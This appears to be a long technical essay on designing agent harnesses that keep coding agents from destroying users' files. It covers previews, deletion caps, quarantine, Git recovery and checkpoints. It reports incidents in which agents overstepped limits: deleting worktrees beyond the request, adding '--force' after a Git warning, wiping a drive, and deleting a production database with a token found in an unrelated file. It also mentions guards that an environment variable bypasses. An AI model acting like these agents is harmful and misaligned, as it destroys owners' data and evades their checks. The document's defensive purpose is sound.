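Other programs have had the same bug. Ernes reported that Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software, followed a junction while wiping one job's workspace and deleted files that other jobs were using. In Blender, a 3D graphics program, loading preferences from an earlier version could empty the folder that an add-on's junction pointed to, according to the bug report *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences*. Python's `rmtree` also deleted the contents of folders that junctions pointed to until version 3.8.

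Agent products have also had bugs in deleting directories that contain links. Version 2.1.205 of Claude Code fixed a bug in which removing a worktree on Windows deleted files outside it if the worktree contained a junction or a directory symlink, according to Anthropic. People often create such links to share one dependency folder across worktrees instead of installing it again in each. The release note doesn't include the number of users who lost files. Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.228* describes a later fix for a background clean-up that deleted a plugin's cache when its only version was a symlink to a developer's working copy.

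The deletion code in these products was part of the program, so one fix could protect everyone who updated. An agent that writes a new deletion script for each task can repeat the old mistake. If the agent in the case of the 48,218 files had instead called `rmtree` on Python 3.8 or later, the function should have removed the junctions without deleting the live files.

On Unix, `rmdir` refuses to remove a symlink, but the equivalent Windows calls succeed on a symlinked folder even if it isn't empty, according to Git's *mingw*, a change to Git's Windows code. During a rebase, Git deletes a log file and then tries to remove the parent folders one by one until it gets an error. On Windows, the expected error didn't occur when Git reached a symlink. Schindelin traced the original report to a tool that replaces folders inside `.git` with symlinks.

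On Windows, the ordinary file-deletion call fails on a symlink to a directory, as Blees (2026) explains in *mingw*. The harness therefore has to identify the link first, then use the directory-deletion call on the link itself, without listing or deleting the contents of the target directory.

### Previews and ceilings

Alexandre Gaubert wanted Claude Code to remove one stale worktree. He approved its suggestion to clean up, and 30 seconds later it had deleted all 29 of his active worktrees and their uncommitted changes. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) calls his approval rubber-stamping. A preview would have shown him that the cleanup would delete 29 folders instead of the one he expected.

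The harness can produce a preview by walking the tree without deleting anything. Suppose Ana asks the agent to delete `old-site`, most of which is older than the session. The harness might show her:

```
old-site/                          212 files    48 MB
    created in this session          9 files     1 MB
    older than this session        203 files    47 MB
    links to remove                  2           photos, fonts
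    mounts to keep                   1           data
```

The file count can reveal the wrong root directory, and the total size can reveal a folder of videos among the build files. Neither shows how important the files are, since a year of lecture notes may be a few small documents. The preview should therefore also name some of the older files, starting with the most recently edited and any that Git isn't tracking. Few people will read all 212 names, but the full list has to be available.

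Ana's approval should apply only to the entries in that listing. The harness stores each path with the details needed for the identity check, then computes a hash of the whole list and attaches her answer to it. During the deletion, the harness uses the stored list instead of the provenance record. Suppose her editor saves `draft-v2.md` in the folder at 10:55, after the preview, and she approves at 10:58. The harness keeps the draft because it isn't on the list. `rmdir` then fails on `old-site`, and she finds out why. If the harness had instead stored her approval of the command `rm -rf old-site`, the command would have deleted the draft.

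A cap on the number of files deleted limits the damage when the preview or the deletion code is wrong. The harness counts deletions and stops at the cap. A person is usually too slow to stop the deletion manually. The script in the junction case reportedly deleted about 540 files per second, and the Cursor user's `D:` drive lost about 5,000 per second.

The most useful limit on removals is the number of entries in the approved listing. In the junction case, a correct preview of the old test copy would have listed 7,946 files and junctions. A harness that stopped after that many removals would have ended the deletion within about 15 seconds. Depending on the order of deletion, up to 7,946 live files could still have been lost, rather than 48,218. If the preview had contained the same mistake as the script, it would have listed about seven times as many files as the copy contained, and the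 developer might have noticed.

A fixed ceiling is simpler but hard to set. People routinely delete the folder of installed packages in a JavaScript project, which can contain tens of thousands of files. A limit of 100 would interrupt this harmless clean-up every time, and users who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. A limit of 100,000 would have allowed the entire loss in the junction case. A low ceiling for files older than the session and a much higher one for files in the provenance record would make more sense.

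### When a deletion stops partway

A recursive deletion can fail partway through, and the harness can't reverse the deletions it has already made. It can reduce this risk by checking for obstacles during the preview. If it finds a mount, a file without an entry or a folder it can't open, it should ask Ana before deleting anything, because a half-deleted project may be less useful to her than a complete one or none at all.

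Some failures appear only during the run. The harness should log each removal as it happens, so that after a crash it knows which files are gone. It then reports what it deleted, what remains and why each remaining entry stayed. The reason determines the next step:

| What happened | Likely reason | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| `rmdir` finds the directory not empty | A kept file, or one that someone has just saved | Name the remaining files and ask |
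| The path crosses a mount | Someone has mounted another directory there | Keep it and report the mount |
| Permission denied | Another account's file, or deliberate protection | Keep it, without changing permissions |
| An error names a path outside the root | A wrong root or a followed link | Stop everything at once |

Agents often treat such errors as obstacles to get around. The agent in the Inklings Codex case added `--force` after Git's warning. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the command ran in quiet mode and printed only failures, so the agent's only sign of the damage was the errors it misread. The harness shouldn't leave the model to judge whether an error is a reason to stop.

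A retry needs a new preview, since the tree has changed and the old approval covered a different list. The harness should also check the result independently of the agent's report. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* describes a manual check of this kind, made after an agent tidied a folder of personal notes. The owner of the notes counted the deletions in the Git commit and opened four of the files the agent said it had kept. The agent's report was accurate, and Git still had every deleted file. For files outside version control, a check after the deletion can show what is missing but cannot restore it.

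## Moving files aside and copying them first

If the harness moves a file into quarantine instead of deleting it, the user can put the file back. Undoing a mistake then takes a few minutes, whereas a wrongly deleted file may be lost. The harness can also copy the file before letting the deletion go ahead. Either way, the old data takes up disk space until someone permanently deletes it.

### A small calculation

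The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in 2,000 of an agent's removals includes a file that Ana still wants, and that losing it costs her $400 on average. Restoring a file from quarantine costs her $5 in time, and she notices 90% of these mistakes before the purge. Storing the average removal for 30 days costs 2 cents, and purging it costs 1 cent.

| Cost per removal | Deletion | Quarantine |
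|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | $400 ÷ 2,000 = 20 cents | (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $400) ÷ 2,000 = 2.2 cents |
| Storage | 0 | 2 cents |
| Purging | 0 | 1 cent |
| Total | 20 cents | 5.2 cents |

At these costs, quarantine is cheaper if more than about one removal in 11,850 is a mistake. If Ana spent ten minutes a month purging the files from 100 removals by hand, at $30 an hour, purging would cost 5 cents per removal. Quarantine would still be cheaper, at 9.2 cents per removal.

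The result changes for scratch files. Suppose that only one in 100,000 removals of unchanged files in the provenance record is a mistake, and that losing the file costs $20. Quarantine then saves about a hundredth of a cent per removal but costs 3 cents, so the harness may as well delete these files outright and move aside only pre-session files.

An average loss of $400 per file could come from 99 files that nobody misses and one worth $40,000. Most people would pay more than the expected cost to avoid losing family photographs, so the calculation probably understates the case for quarantine.

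### Moving a file into quarantine

Suppose Ana asks the agent to remove `/home/ana/site/old-logo.png`. The harness proceeds as follows:

1. It opens a quarantine directory on the same file system as the file.
2. It picks an unused name and creates an information file under that name, containing the original path, the time, the session and the command.
3. It renames the logo into the quarantine directory, using a call that fails if the new name already exists.
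4. If the rename fails, it deletes the information file, leaves the logo where it is and reports the error.

The rename only edits directory entries, so a 40-gigabyte folder moves as quickly as a small image. The inode stays the same, so the file keeps its birth time, permissions and any hard links. The harness can therefore repeat the identity check before a restore.

The inode doesn't contain the original path or the time of removal, so the harness has to record both. It needs the path to put the file back and the time to determine when to purge it. It writes this information before the move, so that a crash can't leave an untraceable file in quarantine. A crash between steps 2 and 3 leaves only an information file with no matching file in quarantine, which does no harm.

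To restore the logo, the harness renames it back to the recorded path, again without overwriting any existing file. If Ana has since saved a new `old-logo.png` there, the harness restores the old one beside it under a different name.

A single rename can move a whole directory, but it also moves anything saved there since the user approved the removal. After the move, the harness can list the directory again, compare the result with the approved list, and return any extra files to their original paths.

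### When the quarantine is on another file system

A rename from one file system to another fails with the error `EXDEV`. On Linux, so does a rename between two mount points of the same file system, which matters for sandboxes built from bind mounts. In both cases, the `mv` command instead copies the file and deletes the original, so the "move" includes a real deletion.

Copying 40 gigabytes at 100 megabytes per second takes almost seven minutes. During that time the destination can fill up, or Ana can edit a file that `mv` has already copied and lose her edit when `mv` deletes the original. Two hard links to one file may also become two separate files.

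If the harness has to copy a file, it should finish writing the copy to disk and compare hashes before it touches the original. It should then run the identity check on the original again and delete it only if nothing has changed. Keeping a quarantine directory on each file system avoids most of this work.

### The freedesktop.org trash

Linux desktops have used such a design for years. The freedesktop.org trash specification, by Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), lets different programs share one trash, so that a file removed in one file manager can be restored in another. A trash directory has two subdirectories. `files` holds the removed files and folders, and `info` holds one small text file for each of them. The one for Ana's logo would read:

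```
[Trash Info]
Path=/home/ana/site/old-logo.png
DeletionDate=2026-10-06T10:40:03
```

Before moving a file to the trash, a program has to create a text file for it in `info`, using the exclusive flag `O_EXCL`, and pick another name if that fails. Two programs that trash files called `notes.txt` at the same moment therefore end up with two separate entries. Programs must not infer a file's original name from its name in `files`, because only the `info` entry is reliable. Ramendik and colleagues class a trashed file without an `info` entry as an emergency, which the program must clearly report.

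Each user has a main trash in the home directory. For files on other disks, a program may use a trash directory at the top of that disk. If that directory is shared, the program must first check that it has the sticky bit set and isn't a symlink. The program may instead copy the file to the home trash or refuse to trash it. If it refuses, it must warn the user clearly and must not erase the file without the user's confirmation. This last rule is useful for agents too, since a harness shouldn't fall back on deletion when quarantine fails.

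The format has no fields for the session or the command, but programs must ignore lines they don't recognise, so a harness can add its own. The location is a bigger problem because the home trash belongs to the user's account, and an agent running under that account can empty it with a single `rm -rf`. A harness needs a quarantine that the agent's sandbox cannot write to.

### Commands that skip the trash

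The three main desktop systems organise their bins in similar ways.

| System | Location | How it remembers the original path | Automatic purging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux desktops | Home directory, or the top of another disk | A text file in `info` | Depends on the desktop |
| macOS | `~/.Trash`, or `.Trashes` on another disk | The Finder's own folder records | After 30 days, if the user turns this on |
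| Windows | `$Recycle.Bin` on each drive | A small file paired with each removed item | When the bin reaches its size limit, or on a schedule |

Deletion from the command line usually skips all three. Like `rm`, the Windows commands `del` and `rmdir` and PowerShell's `Remove-Item` don't use the bin. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity agent shared the agent's explanation of how it had wiped much of the `C:` drive. The agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, in which the lone backslash means the top of the current drive, and that none of the files had gone to the Recycle Bin. Its account matches how the command works.

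Linux desktops often include `gio trash`, which moves files to the trash, and recent versions of macOS have a `trash` command. Replacing `rm` with one of these through a shell alias helps only a little, because scripts don't normally use aliases and a Python program calls `unlink` without going through the shell. Moving a file to the macOS trash with `mv notes.txt ~/.Trash/` is risky because `mv` replaces any `notes.txt` already there. The Finder also has no record of where the file came from.

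Windows Explorer may delete a file permanently when it is too large for the Recycle Bin or on a network drive. Explorer normally warns the user first, but an agent that has turned off confirmations won't see the warning.

### How Gemini CLI lost files by moving them

On 21 July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files by moving them. The user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, described the loss in GitHub issue #4586. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create a new folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files.

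Gupta's explanation, as a news report held by the AI Incident Database summarises it, is that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist. With three files and a missing folder named `archive`, the sequence would be:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `mkdir archive` | Fails, and the agent doesn't notice |
| `move a.txt archive` | `a.txt` becomes a file named `archive` |
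| `move b.txt archive` | `b.txt` replaces it, and the contents of `a.txt` are gone |
| `move c.txt archive` | `c.txt` replaces it, and only its contents remain |

Gupta then asked the agent to undo the moves, but it couldn't find the files. In its apology, quoted on Slashdot, the model wrote that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently".

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. At an interactive prompt, `move` prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, but in a batch script it replaces the file without confirmation. PowerShell's move command does not replace an existing file unless the caller adds `-Force`. The files could have disappeared this way only if the harness ran the commands in a way that suppressed the confirmation prompt.

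Linux's `mv` has the same two meanings, and it normally replaces the earlier file without prompting when a script moves files one at a time. In the GNU command `mv -n -t archive a.txt`, `-t` makes the command fail if `archive` isn't an existing directory, and `-n` prevents overwriting. If a harness opens its quarantine directory first and then moves files relative to that handle, a missing directory causes an error before any file is moved.

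### Copying a file before changing it

Quarantine works for removals, but if an agent is about to overwrite or truncate a file, the harness has to copy the old contents first.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that runs the model in one process, without access to the user's files, and an engine in another. The engine checks the model's tool calls and carries out those it accepts. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the contents and metadata of whatever the action will affect. Chronicle names each copy by a SHA-256 hash of the contents and links it to the action, the time and the result of the safety check. The user can restore a copy with the command `chronicle rollback`. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. The model's process can't alter them.

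The copies can save a file only if the engine can identify in advance which files an action will affect. A call to a file-deletion tool includes the path. With `python cleanup.py`, the files depend on what the script does when it runs, and Fokou doesn't explain how Chronicle would identify them. Several of the worst incidents involved such scripts and shell commands.

The limit of 100 snapshots is also low for a busy agent. If the oldest snapshots are removed first, an agent that rewrites files 100 times in an afternoon loses the copy of a file it deleted that morning. A separate allowance for files that existed before the session would keep routine edits to scratch files from displacing the only copy of Ana's thesis.

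Fokou tested the engine with 280 adversarial tool calls, and the default configuration blocked 98.9% of them. The evaluation also measured false alarms and delay, but not how often Chronicle restores a file correctly, so there is no evidence yet for that part of the design.

Copying a file before every change can be slow, but Btrfs, APFS and suitably configured XFS can clone it quickly because the clone shares the original's data blocks until one of the two changes. A hard link is as quick to create but protects the data only against deletion.

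### File-system snapshots

A file system that supports snapshots can preserve all its files at once. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to a different place on the disk, and the snapshot still refers to the old data. Taking a snapshot is therefore almost instant, and the snapshot uses more space only as files change. ZFS and Btrfs work this way. Time Machine on a Mac takes a local snapshot about once an hour and keeps it for a day.

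Snapshots protect files from any program, even a script whose effects nobody predicted, but they don't contain changes made since the last snapshot. If the system takes a snapshot at 10:00, Ana writes a page at 10:05 and the agent deletes it at 10:40, no snapshot contains the page. With hourly snapshots, a user who loses a file she has been editing steadily loses half an hour of changes on average.

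The harness could take a snapshot of the file system at the start of each session, preserving every file as it was before the agent could touch it. Ana would usually restore only the missing files, since rolling back the whole disk would also undo her own work. The snapshot doesn't include work she does during the session, so that work still needs quarantine or copying.

Snapshots are normally stored on the same disk as the files, so they are lost if that disk fails. An agent with administrator rights can also usually delete snapshots.

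### Backups within reach of the same command

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its production database on a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production volume and removed access to its backups.

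Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described months of customer data as wiped out. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. Reports of permanent loss were therefore wrong, or at least premature.

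Crane and Railway still disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane said the request had deleted them, and he quoted the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had spread to the backups' records and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies of every customer's data for disasters. Abdelwahab didn't specify which copy the company restored from, but the agent's request had not destroyed it.

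Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. An employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

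A delay of 48 hours is short for a small company. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. The delay also helps only if the token used to request the deletion can't also be used to cancel the delay.

A backup should therefore need a different credential from the original, and no single command should be able to delete both. In Grigorev's case, too, one `terraform destroy` removed the database and its automatic backups. An external drive that is always connected to a personal computer does not meet these conditions, because `rm` can delete files on it as it can in any other folder. A synchronised folder offers only partial protection. Deletions spread to the other devices, although the service may keep the deleted files for a while, as iCloud did with the Davidov family's photographs. A backup server that logs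 in to the computer and collects the files is safer, because the computer holds no credential for deleting the copies.

### Full disks

People often ask an agent to delete files because the disk is full. Moving the files to quarantine on the same disk frees no space, and a snapshot can keep the data on the disk even after the agent deletes them.

The harness can reduce this problem by immediately deleting unchanged scratch files and build output, which often take up most of the space. For the rest, it can show Ana that 12 gigabytes are in quarantine and offer to purge them now. It shouldn't silently delete the oldest items when the quarantine reaches its size limit, because a runaway deletion could then push out the files Ana most needs to restore.

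### Secrets and personal data

Some files should be deleted without keeping a copy. If Ana asks the agent to destroy a file of passwords or a customer's medical records, a copy in quarantine defeats her purpose, and she may not know it exists. The harness needs a separate operation for permanent destruction that skips the quarantine. Only the user should be able to approve it, because an agent that could use it freely could bypass every protection in this section.

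Even then, the data may survive in snapshots, backups and earlier copies in the quarantine. The harness should list the ones it knows of so that Ana can decide about each. Overwriting the file first is unreliable on a solid-state drive, because the drive may write the new bytes to a different place. Changing a leaked password or access key is more effective than destroying the file that contains it. For other data, the harness can encrypt each item in quarantine with its own key and destroy the key when the item must be deleted, although this doesn't remove any unencrypted blocks left over from the original file.

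### Programs that still find the file

If a web server is writing to `access.log` when the harness moves the log, new entries go into the quarantined file and are deleted when it is purged. Before the move, the harness can check for open file handles and ask the user to stop the program.

If the quarantine is a folder inside the project, programs that search for files by pattern may still use the files in it. A test runner may run the old tests, and a web server may publish the old pages. The agent may also find a removed function in a text search and treat it as current code. The quarantine therefore belongs outside the project, in a place that search tools and file synchronisation skip.

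Moving a folder can also break relative links. Once the folder is in quarantine, a symlink inside it to `../shared` points to a different place or to nothing. Restoring the folder repairs the link, but a purge that follows the link could delete something unrelated, so the purge must obey the same rules as any other recursive deletion.

### Who may empty the quarantine

The agent must not be able to purge quarantined files, since it could then delete any file by quarantining it and purging it. It can suggest a purge, but files are purged only when the user decides or on a fixed schedule. Ramendik and colleagues accept automatic cleaning as long as the user knows about it. They also mention reports of people who stored important documents in the trash and lost them at the next cleaning.

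Roboflow, which makes tools for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted items in a trash for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, compared with 48 hours at Railway. Users can empty Roboflow's trash early, and administrators can restrict who may move items into it or restore them. For an agent, the permission to empty the trash needs the tightest restriction.

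A harness on a personal computer could count only the days the user works there towards the retention period. If Ana goes on holiday for three weeks, a 30-day period would still leave her time to notice a missing folder after she returns. Before each purge, the harness should show her the largest and most recently edited pre-session files due to be purged. She is more likely to recognise a file she needs from its name and original path than from a message that 340 items are about to expire.

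## Removal under version control and agent checkpoints

Many projects that agents work on keep old versions of their files in Git. If an agent deletes a committed file, the user can usually get it back in seconds. But the same folder often holds hours of work that Git has never stored, and some common clean-up commands delete exactly that work.

### Where Git keeps old versions

A Git project has a working tree, which is the set of ordinary files that Ana edits, and a hidden folder named `.git`, which holds the history. When she runs `git add index.html`, Git computes a hash of the file's contents and saves a compressed copy in `.git` under that hash. It then lists the file's name and hash in the index, which describes what the next commit will contain. Git users call this staging the file, a different sense of the word from holding an agent's changes apart until the user accepts them. `git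 commit` saves what the index describes as a lasting record and links it to the previous commit.

Deleting `index.html` from the working tree doesn't affect the copy in `.git`. `git restore index.html` looks up the file's hash in the index, reads the copy and writes the file again. Safari Books Online's *Using git rm* explains that committing the deletion leaves the versions from earlier commits in the object store, the part of `.git` that holds file contents.

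Restoring a deleted file creates a new file with its own inode and birth time. If the agent deletes `index.html` at 10:40 and restores it at 10:42, a simple provenance record would list the file as the agent's. The harness should still treat it as a pre-session file.

### The check in `git rm`

`git rm` deletes a file from both the working tree and the index. According to the *git-rm* page of Git's manual, the command fails unless the file matches the latest commit and has no staged changes. Any file it deletes therefore has a full copy in the history.

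Unlike the creation-only rule, this check doesn't depend on who made the file. It passes a page that Ana committed in 2019 but not a script that the agent wrote a minute ago. The agent still needs Ana's permission to delete the page, but the check makes a mistaken deletion easy to reverse.

The `-f` option turns the check off, and an agent that meets a refusal may simply add it. A harness could reasonably treat `git rm -f` like plain `rm`. Several other details can also surprise an agent:

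- With `--cached`, the command removes the file only from the index. The file stays on Ana's disk as an untracked file, but once she commits and shares the change, Git deletes the file from a colleague's working tree at the next pull.
- If the agent quotes a pattern, as in `git rm 'd*'`, Git expands it and matches across folder boundaries, so the pattern also covers everything in a folder named `d2`. Adding `-n` lists the files without deleting them.
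- When the agent removes a submodule (a repository nested inside another), Git treats ignored files in it as expendable and deletes them without refusing.

### Clearing away uncommitted work

Unlike `git rm`, `git clean` deletes only files that Git doesn't track, so the latest commit normally has no copy of them. The *git-clean* page of Git's manual describes how the command requires `-f` by default, but this barely slows an agent, which will include the option from the start. The command enters untracked folders only with `-d`, and it leaves nested repositories alone unless the caller gives `-f` twice.

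Projects usually have a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that Git should leave out, such as build output. `git clean` does not delete these files unless the caller adds `-x`, which deletes them along with other untracked files, or `-X`, which deletes only the ignored files. The manual suggests `-X` for rebuilding a project from scratch while keeping files that people made by hand. But developers also ignore some handmade files, particularly `.env` files with passwords and local settings, and the project's owner may have no other copy.

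`git reset --hard` returns tracked files to their state in a chosen commit, by default the latest. Suppose Ana has spent 40 minutes editing `about.html` without staging it, and the agent breaks `index.html` and runs this command to start again. Git reverts both files, and Ana's edits are lost because they were never saved in `.git`. Running `git restore index.html` would have reverted only that file.

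According to Git's manual for version 2.55, from June 2026, a hard reset also removes tracked files that the chosen commit doesn't contain, and it may overwrite untracked ones. Hamano (2016), who maintains Git, explained on its mailing list that a hard reset also deletes a file that someone has staged but never committed, but keeps a file that is in neither the index nor the latest commit. He conceded that this might look like discarding more than necessary, but defended it because it lets people restart a failed merge. The user can still recover the staged text, because Git saved a copy when the file was staged, but has to search for it with `git fsck --lost-found`, which returns the contents without the file name.

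An agent that only needs to move the branch back to an earlier commit can use `git reset --keep`, which stops if it would overwrite local edits. The similar `--merge` option is less safe than its description suggests. The manual's tables show that it discards a change that Ana has staged, even when the target is the current commit. Git saves the branch's old position as `ORIG_HEAD` before any such reset. The agent can use this to find the old commits again, but not to recover uncommitted work.

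### Saving changes with `git stash`

`git stash` saves changes to tracked files in a special commit outside any branch, then returns the working tree to the latest commit. According to the *git-stash* page of Git's manual, `-u` also saves untracked files, and `-a` saves both untracked and ignored files. Git then removes these files from the folder. An agent that needs a clean folder should use `git stash -u` instead of combining `git reset --hard` with `git clean`. It should also tell Ana, who will otherwise find her files missing.

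All the worktrees of a repository share one stash list, so agents working in parallel can pop each other's entries. If an agent runs `git stash` when there is nothing to save, Git adds no entry. A later `git stash pop` then applies and removes the newest entry on the list, which may belong to Ana or to another agent. To avoid this, the agent can record the hash of the entry it created and apply that one.

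A harness can also save tracked files without changing the working tree. `git stash create` makes a stash commit, and `git stash store` adds it to the stash list. Running both before a risky command takes little time in most projects, but it doesn't save untracked files.

### What each command destroys

The table assumes that each reset goes to the latest commit.

| File's state | `rm` | `git rm` | `git clean -fd` | `git reset --hard` | `git stash` |
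|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed and unchanged | Deletes it | Deletes it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Staged, not committed | Deletes the file but not the staged copy | Refuses, unless forced | Leaves it | Reverts it, or deletes it if new | Saves the changes, then reverts or removes it |
| Modified, not staged | Deletes it with the edits | Refuses, unless forced | Leaves it | Discards the edits | Saves the edits, then reverts it |
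| Untracked | Deletes it | Leaves it | Deletes it | Usually leaves it | Leaves it, or saves and removes it with `-u` |
| Ignored | Deletes it | Leaves it | Leaves it, or deletes it with `-x` | Usually leaves it | Leaves it, or saves and removes it with `-a` |

What Ana can recover, and for how long, depends on whether Git ever stored the contents.

| What she lost | What Git can restore | Default period |
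|---|---|---|
| A committed file | The committed version | No limit while a branch or tag leads to the commit |
| Commits that a reset removed from the branch | Every file in them | 30 days after the reset |
| Staged contents that a reset or `git rm -f` removed | The contents, often without the name | Two weeks from staging |
| Edits that she never staged | The last staged or committed version, without the edits | None for the edits |
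| An untracked or ignored file | Nothing, unless a stash includes it | None |
| Files in a stash | Everything in the entry | No expiry |
| Files in a dropped stash entry | Everything, if `git fsck` finds the entry | Two weeks from stashing |

The 30 days come from the reflog, a local list of the positions each branch has had. According to Git's configuration reference, reflog entries last 90 days, or 30 if the branch no longer leads to the commit. Stash entries expired in the same way until a 2008 change by Hamano, *Make default expiration period of reflog used for stash infinite*, removed the limit.

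Git applies these periods only when its garbage collector runs. The collector starts automatically when a repository has around 6,700 separately stored objects, so a small project may keep lost data for much longer. Git counts the two weeks from when it wrote the data, so a month-old stash entry may disappear soon after someone drops it. An agent trying to free disk space could also run `git gc --prune=now`, which skips the two weeks.

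### Two gaps in the protection

Git does not store untracked or ignored files. In many projects these include databases, large data sets, passwords and the newest work, because people tend to commit a file only once it's in reasonable shape. Adding every file on the disk to Git would be too slow to be practical, for the reasons Zhong and colleagues give.

An agent can also delete the history itself, which is normally stored in the `.git` directory. Running `rm -rf site` removes the working tree and `.git` together, as happened to the developer who reported losing 48,218 files. Pushing commits to a server protects them, but `git push` doesn't normally copy the stash, the reflog or the index. A linked worktree's history is in the main repository, so deleting the worktree's folder destroys uncommitted changes but not commits.

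### A commit that spread a mass deletion

Version control can also copy a mistaken deletion to other machines. *When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026) describes such a case. Bob is an autonomous coding agent that keeps its code, notes and task list in one Git repository. In March 2026 it made a commit that deleted 11,632 files, or 1.3 million lines.

According to the post, the problem came from a commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. The hook set aside uncommitted changes, ran its checks on what remained and then put the changes back. Bob says this left thousands of files marked as deleted in the index although they were still on the disk, and a broad `git add` then staged the deletions.

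The last part of this explanation is doubtful. If the index marks a file as deleted, the deletion is already staged, and `git add -A` would normally add the file back because it is still on the disk. It seems more likely that the commit used the faulty index directly, or that the files were briefly missing from the disk when `git add` ran.

After Bob's commit reached the shared server, Erik, the developer who looks after the agent, reset the branch there to an earlier commit. But Bob's own copy still contained the deletions. Git treated them as new commits on top of the restored branch, and Bob's next session pushed them again. Erik had to turn off the server's branch protection to repeat the reset, and he also had to correct Bob's copy. He lost no data permanently because the older commits were intact.

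Bob's post describes three guards against a repeat:

1. Before a commit, a script counts the staged deletions, leaving out any file that still exists on the disk.
2. Before a push, a second script examines every outgoing commit and blocks the push if one deletes more than 50 files.
3. A third script blocks the push if someone has moved the server's branch back, as Erik did.

According to Bob, the 11,632 files were still on the disk, so the published version of the first guard would have counted none of them and let the commit through. The second guard would have stopped the push. All three guards run on the agent's machine, and setting an environment variable bypasses them. The third guard's error message prints the command for doing so. A limit on the server would be harder for the agent to bypass.

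### Checkpoints in Claude Code

Several agent products save earlier states of the user's files, called checkpoints, so people can undo changes without knowing Git. Claude Code creates one at every prompt and copies a file before its file tools change it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps up to 100 checkpoints per session and, by default, retains them for about 30 days after the session last saved one.

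These checkpoints don't track shell commands, and the file tools they do track don't delete files. A copy of the documentation on Claude Almanac gives `rm file.txt` as its first example of a change that a user can't rewind. If Claude has changed files only through the shell since a given prompt, the menu for that prompt offers to restore the conversation but not the code. A deleted file may still be recoverable if Claude had edited it earlier in the session. For example, if Claude changed `about.html` with a file tool at 10:10 and ran `rm about.html` at 10:40, the copy from just before 10:10 should still exist.

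Rewinding also does not undo most edits by sub-agents. It skips any path that is a symlink or hard link and warns the user about the skipped files. It can skip many files in JavaScript projects that use pnpm, a package manager that hard-links files into place.

According to Anthropic's guide for developers, rewinding to a checkpoint deletes files created since then. Suppose the agent created `notes.md` with a file tool at 10:10 and Ana added two paragraphs at 10:25. Under this rule, rewinding to a 10:05 checkpoint would delete the file, including her paragraphs. An undo feature should therefore run the same identity check as any other deletion.

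### Shadow repositories

In some other products, the harness saves snapshots in a shadow repository, a second Git repository outside the project, which leaves the user's own history untouched. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, each checkpoint contains a snapshot of the project's files, the conversation so far, and the tool call that was about to run. The `/restore` command reverts the project's files and proposes the same tool call again. According to IBM's *Checkpointing*, the harness in IBM's terminal agent takes a snapshot when the user approves an operation that modifies files, such as `write_file` or `replace`.

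A snapshot of the whole project can recover a file deleted by a shell command, even if the command didn't trigger the snapshot. Suppose the harness takes a snapshot at 10:20, before an edit to `index.html`, and the agent deletes `about.html` with `rm` at 10:40. Restoring the snapshot brings back the 10:20 version of `about.html`. If the agent runs `rm` before the first snapshot, there is nothing to restore. Restoring a snapshot also reverts all the other files, including any that Ana has edited since 10:20, so it's safer to copy only the missing file out of the shadow repository with Git.

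Users may believe they have checkpoints when they don't. Gemini CLI and Tabnine's command-line agent turn checkpointing off by default. Tabnine's version also needs Git on the machine, and without it the feature silently saves no snapshots.

Shadow repositories have the same limitations as Git. If a shadow repository follows the project's `.gitignore`, its snapshots omit the ignored files. IBM stores its shadow repositories in `~/.bob/history`, so an accidental `rm -rf ~` would delete both the project and its snapshots. Project snapshots also can't restore files outside the project, such as those elsewhere in the home directory.

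| Product | What it saves | Can it restore a file deleted with `rm`? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its file tools change | No, apart from copies made before earlier edits | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | The project's files | Only from an earlier snapshot | No |
| IBM's terminal agent | The project's files | Only from an earlier snapshot | Not stated |
| Tabnine's command-line agent | Git snapshots of the project | Only from an earlier snapshot | No |

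CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, for another coding agent, describes the same limit as Claude Code's documentation and also uses `rm` as an example.

### Operation logs and research on rollback

OPENDEV, an open-source terminal agent, tracks file changes in an operation log so that they can be rolled back. The log is one of four stores that the program keeps (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). Undoing changes means working backwards through the log, and reversing an overwrite or a deletion requires the old contents as well as the name of the operation. OPENDEV also passes its undo manager to sub-agents, so their tools can use the same mechanism as the main agent's. In Claude Code, by contrast, most sub-agent edits fall outside the user's checkpoints.

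Like Fokou's Chronicle, an operation log can save old contents only if the harness knows in advance which files a command will affect.

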